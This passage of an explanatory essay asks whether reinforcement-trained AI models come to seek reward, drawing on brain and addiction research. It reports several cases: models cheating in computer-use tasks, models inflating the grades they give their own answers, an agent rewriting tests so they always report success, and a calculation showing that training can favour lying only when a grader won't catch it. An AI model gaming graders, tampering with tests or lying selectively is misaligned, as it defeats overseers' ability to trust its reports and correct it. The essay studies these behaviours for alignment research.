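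Some training tasks that involved operating a computer accidentally rewarded a form of cheating, and the model then cheated in other such tasks. This is an example of claim 1 and requires no desire for reward. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. This is strong evidence of a problem with the model's behaviour, but the cheating could come from many narrow habits or from a general pursuit of reward.

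Anthropic's steering experiment only weakened the representation of grading. The company noted that strengthening this representation would test more directly whether it makes models behave badly in general. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* later took a similar approach and found that steering a model towards the idea of an automated grader, rather than a human one, made the model less aligned.

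It is less clear what the steering changed. The researchers used a tool that lists the words most closely linked to an internal direction. The words at the automated end were mostly about code, computers and robots, while those at the human end included "thoughtful" and "warmly". The steering may therefore have made the model act less like a considerate person and more like a machine, without making it want reward more. The word lists also did little to explain the wider changes in the model's personality. A useful control would be to steer the model towards computers and code with no mention of grading.

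### Models that mark their own work

In all these experiments, someone other than the model controlled the grader. Africa and Ting gave models control of their own scores in *Does self-evaluation enable wireheading in language models?*, a study published by the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The model graded each of its answers, and in one condition this grade determined its reward.

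Suppose a model grades its own answers, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and receives those grades as reward. If it gets 60% of its answers right and grades them accurately, its average reward is 0.6. Raising its accuracy to 70% would add 0.1, while giving every answer a 1 would add 0.4 and take no extra skill. Training also has constant opportunities to strengthen high grades, because the model produces a grade with every answer, unlike the learner that presses a button once in a million episodes.

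As this arithmetic predicts, Africa and Ting found that when the models' own grades determined their reward, the grades rose substantially but accuracy did not. The inflation was greatest on ambiguous tasks such as summarising, perhaps because a generous grade for a summary is rarely an obvious error.

Outwardly, this is wireheading, but it is evidence only for claim 1, because reward would strengthen the tendency to give high grades even in a model that did not know the grades affected its reward. It also does not establish claim 3, because the models had already been trained with reward before they made these choices.

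When Africa and Ting stopped the self-assigned grades from affecting reward, the models inflated them less, although they could still be overconfident. This change removes the direct incentive to inflate, but Africa and Ting warn that it may not be enough for a model that understands its situation. Such a model could still inflate its grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether its developers release it.

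## How much do brains tell us about reinforcement-trained AI?

Both optimists and pessimists about AI and reward use people as evidence. Turner makes the optimistic argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people learn by reinforcement, yet most don't wirehead. Like Turner's rubbish-collecting robot, they refuse in order to protect values they already have, such as caring about dogs. A trained AI might do the same.

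The pessimistic argument starts from the same premise. People learn by reinforcement, and some people and many animals work hard for drugs or brain stimulation once they can get them. A capable AI could find a way to control its own reward, so the argument concludes that it would pursue reward too.

Reinforcement can produce a desire for reward but doesn't always. Two cases are enough to show this, a patient who tampers with a stimulator and a person who understands wireheading and refuses it. But Turner and the pessimists disagree about what usually happens, and the human cases could show that only if they were a fair sample.

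### Almost nobody has had the chance

Very few people have ever had an electrode in their reward circuits and a button to control it. The fact that everyone else has never pressed such a button is no evidence of whether they would have liked it. We can learn only from people who could get a powerful artificial reward and know roughly what it would do to them.

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that people often avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Some who are already addicted take medication to make the drug less rewarding, such as disulfiram, which makes drinking alcohol unpleasant, or naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids. This is good evidence for Turner's view, because these people foresee a large reward and act on their existing values to prevent it. However, people also avoid drugs because they are illegal, expensive and bad for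 their health, so a legal and harmless drug would be a fairer test.

An example in Turner's own essay favours the pessimists. Turner thinks most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure counts as the signal, this would be a small case of claim 3, a preference for the signal without its source. Turner is only guessing what people would choose, but the guess fits Turner's expectation that AI systems will have a weak desire for reward.

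A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target* who has researched dopamine and decision-making thinks people do pursue reward, but badly. When someone considers the experience machine, they imagine a few vivid outcomes and roughly average the rewards they predict. Suppose they picture two pleasant days, worth 2 each, and their family's grief, worth −10. The average is −2, so they refuse to plug in. A better planner might count 10,000 pleasant days at 2 each and 100 days of guilt at −10 each, get a total of 19,000, and plug in. On this view, a more capable AI would pursue reward more strictly than people do.

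The theory implies that people who think carefully should be more willing to enter the machine. But in surveys, philosophers agree to enter about as rarely as students do. Someone could also count every day correctly and still refuse for her family's sake. The contributor knows of no neuroscience that directly tests whether people pursue reward, and is not sure how anyone could test it.

Even if the optimistic argument succeeds, it is only partly reassuring. To a programmer who wrote the reward function, a person taking naltrexone would look like an agent that edits its reward to protect its own values. *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* similarly remarks that people who don't want to wirehead are not pursuing the objective their brain's reward system encodes. An AI like them would not wirehead, but it might pursue something its developers don't like.

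### Safeguards from evolution

People may also resist wireheading because they evolved to. Tomasik (2014) argues that if a drug is common enough in an animal's surroundings, evolution will favour animals that find it less rewarding. A gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some human populations may be an example.

Satiation and boredom are more general safeguards. Suppose an animal's first meal is worth 10, each further meal is worth half as much as the one before, and exploring is worth 4. The animal eats twice, then goes exploring because a third meal would be worth only 2.5. Without satiation, it would keep eating. In AI training, the thousandth correct answer usually earns as much reward as the first, so a model has no such reason to stop. Some of people's moderation therefore comes from rewards that shrink with repetition, which AI systems lack unless their developers add them.

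Tomasik also notes that people can't simply decide what to believe. An animal running from a predator can't calm itself by deciding that it is lying on a beach. A program that could rewrite its own code might be able to change its beliefs this way, although Tomasik expects a sophisticated program to refuse if it judged the change by its current goals.

These safeguards can't fully explain why someone would turn down electrodes or purified cocaine, because evolution had no chance to develop specific defences against them. Developers can also correct a faulty grader in days, whereas evolution takes many generations to correct a faulty reward.

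### Is rich food a mild form of wireheading?

Tomasik says a friend suggested that society is moving towards wireheading through junk food, films, video games and sex with birth control. If these count as wireheading, most people do it a little, and the optimistic argument starts from a false premise.

But a cake triggers the reward signal in the ordinary way, when someone eats it. The person is exploiting a rule that evolved when sugar was scarcer, much as an AI model exploits a grader that gives too many points for a certain phrase. Neither has to want the signal to do this. Artificial sweetener is closer to wireheading, since it produces the taste without the energy that made sweetness worth rewarding. Still, most people don't organise their lives around sweet things, which suggests that they want the signal only weakly, if at all.

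### A small share might be enough

The pessimist's argument could hold even if most AI systems wouldn't seek reward. If developers trained 100 systems separately, and each had a 1% chance of strongly wanting control of its reward, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Other people can usually restrain someone with an addiction because they have roughly equal power, but they might be unable to restrain a much more capable AI.

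The share of people who become addicted is still a poor estimate of the share of AI systems that would seek reward. People differ in their genes and histories, whereas all copies of one model share the same connections. If one copy seeks reward in a given situation, the others probably will too. Testing one copy is therefore more informative than testing one person, but a mistake would affect every copy.

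### Brains and language models compared

How far the human evidence applies to AI also depends on how easily each learner can change its own reward. People can't alter the scoring rules in their hypothalamus and brainstem without drugs or surgery. A language model's score comes from a grader outside it, such as a program that runs tests on its code, and the model may be able to edit those tests. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of an agent that replaces them with code that always reports success. Easier access makes tampering more likely during training, and each success reinforces it. After release there is usually no grader to tamper with, but habits learned from tampering may remain.

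People can feel at least some of the effects of their reward signal. A language model usually receives no reward as input while it acts, because the training program calculates the score only after the model has finished. This makes a craving like a drug user's less likely, because the model never has the sensation it would crave. It can still have a concept of the grader's approval and aim for that, as late checkpoints of o3 seemed to do. Tests that the model can run itself are an intermediate case, because the model sees a test pass before the reward arrives, much as a rat hears the feeder click before it eats.

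Brains keep learning throughout life, so one dose of a drug can change what a person wants next. Developers usually stop updating a language model's connections before release. If the released model found a way to raise its score, it could use it again within the same task, but the experience would not permanently change what it wants. This makes it less likely than a person to become hooked during use. During training, the model is at greater risk. A person can decide never to try cocaine, but a model can't avoid tasks that the grader marks wrongly, because it doesn't choose what it trains on.

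People also have many drives that compete with one another. Adam Marblestone, a researcher on AI and the brain, writes in Asterisk that the brain rewards play, exploration and social bonding as well as food and warmth. Even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different parts of its learning centre. AI training often combines everything into one score, so a learner has less to lose by pursuing that score alone, which makes reward-seeking more likely. Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict human writing, makes it less likely, because the model learns to imitate people who care about many things. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes suggests that this imitation is a source of good behaviour in language models, and that further reinforcement learning gradually dilutes it.

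The most important difference may be what the learner knows before its first reward. A rat doesn't know it has a reward signal, and people may read about dopamine only long after they start caring about food and friends. A pretrained model has learned about graders before any grader scores it, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. That makes reward-seeking more likely than in animals and weakens the comparison with people.

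These differences limit what each biological finding can support.

| Finding in animals or people | What it supports about AI | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rats press levers for brain stimulation | A signal that a learner can trigger may strengthen the triggering | Whether a model without such a lever would look for one |
| Some rats pursue an object paired with stimulation but won't work for the stimulation alone | A signal can direct wanting without being what the learner wants | Whether this holds for a learner that knows about the signal |
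| Some patients ask for more stimulation | A learner with many other aims can want an internal state | Whether a model that feels no reward can want one |
| Most people who try cocaine never become dependent | A strong reward need not take over a learner | How often it would take over an AI system |
| People take medicine that makes a drug less rewarding | A learner can defend its values against its own reward signal | Whether those values would suit its developers |

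### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes thinks human kindness depends on a kind of reward that AI training rarely uses. *Reward Function Design* calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. Points for winning a game are a behaviorist reward, and so is a grader's score for a model's text. Byrnes proposes that the rewards behind human social drives also depend on what the person is thinking.

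In this theory, the brain has two parts. A learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts with almost no knowledge and builds a model of the world. A steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains rules fixed by evolution. These can include a rule that reacts to the sight of a large spider, but not one for "a scientist I admire", because that idea forms during life, in neurons that no fixed rule could identify beforehand. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) calls this a symbol grounding problem.

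Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits called Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Suppose someone sees a spider and the steering subsystem raises an alarm. An assessor learns to associate the alarm with the thoughts that were active at that moment. If the person closes their eyes but still believes the spider is near, the assessor predicts an alarm from the thought alone, and the steering subsystem responds with a real negative reward. Without this prediction, closing one's eyes would bring relief, and people would learn to treat unseen spiders as harmless.

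Social rewards could work in the same way. A person who realises that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment feels good at that moment, although nothing outside them has changed. It can also hurt to believe that a distant friend is suffering, even without seeing or hearing them.

A reward that depends only on behaviour can punish only the lies that someone catches. Suppose that a model has 100 chances to lie and the grader would notice 80 of the lies. A lie scores 1 if the grader misses it and −5 if the grader notices it, and honesty scores 0. Always lying scores 20 − 400, or −380, never lying scores 0, and lying only when the grader won't notice scores 20, so training favours selective lying. Byrnes doubts that setting traps would solve this. A prisoner punished for several failed escapes will still leave if the guards disappear and the door is open. A reward that depended on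 thoughts could penalise planning a lie even if nobody would ever discover it.

This could explain why Byrnes would refuse to press a button that would give him a bubble tea but secretly destroy a planet of happy aliens. It also weakens the optimistic argument. If people resist some tempting rewards because their brains respond to their thoughts, a model scored only on its output lacks that protection.

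But rewards that depend on thoughts have their own problems. Byrnes suggests that people get a small reward whenever they imagine others admiring them, perhaps 10,000 times a day, and calls this an almost universal addiction. If so, people feeling ordinary pride are triggering their own reward without the approval that normally causes it. Curiosity rewards also depend on the learner's thoughts, and Byrnes expects them to make AI harder to align. Rewarding a model for its thoughts could also favour thoughts that fool the system that reads them.

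Byrnes's argument is mainly about future AI that learns the way the brain does. Byrnes applies it to language models only if most of their ability comes from reinforcement learning rather than imitation. After comments from readers, Byrnes put less weight on the claim that small deceptions lead smoothly to large ones, and accepted that AI assistants might stop a model's deception from growing too far. A deceptive model also wouldn't necessarily want reward, since it might lie to finish a scientific paper it cared about.

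### The case for studying innate rewards

Marblestone proposes a research programme based on Byrnes's theory. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered building networks and making them learn from errors, but have explored much less which signals should train them. The brain may use hundreds or thousands of such signals. Marblestone suggests comparing related species with different social instincts to find which signals make animals care about one another. He thinks this could turn Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should have something like a maternal instinct into a real, if speculative, research project.

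Some evidence fits Byrnes's theory, which requires many specialised rules in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues found that these regions contain a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types. Catherine Dulac's laboratory has identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help to make isolation unpleasant and company attractive.

Songbirds are the closest example of a reward that depends on something inside the animal. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond according to how closely each note matches the remembered song. When the bird sings to a mate, its brain suppresses these responses. The reward therefore depends on a memory and on the social situation, not just on the sound. But comparing a note with a memory is much simpler than recognising a plan to deceive,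 and the songbird experiments don't show that any brain circuit can recognise such a plan.

Marblestone says the details of the theory are far from validated, and he expects that testing it would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. He also accepts that the theory would be of little use to AI safety if language models can become generally intelligent without learning as brains do. Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* argues that language models and reinforcement learning agents are too different to extrapolate from one to the other.

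Byrnes lists Steven Pinker and Joshua Tenenbaum among the scientists who would probably reject the theory's starting point, that the cortex learns from scratch. If evolution built in some of people's concepts as well as their rewards, human values are weaker evidence about what reward alone can produce. Byrnes replies that a learner needs rewards to want anything. His example is MuZero, a program that learns to play games, which would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. This is a good reason to think that rewards are necessary, but evolution could have supplied concepts too.

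Other critics doubt that social instincts would be enough. A participant in the discussion of *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* points out that nobody proposes using children or chimpanzees to supervise AI, and sees a huge gap between early social learning and the hard part of alignment. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, note that social norms and institutions don't constrain AI systems as they do people. Human decency may depend on those norms and institutions as well as on social instincts.

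An AI could learn the way the brain does without having the brain's drives. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes notes that programmers could give a brain-like AI any innate drive they liked, such as a drive to predict stock prices. Byrnes expects such systems to have dangerous and thoroughly non-human motives unless people work to prevent this.
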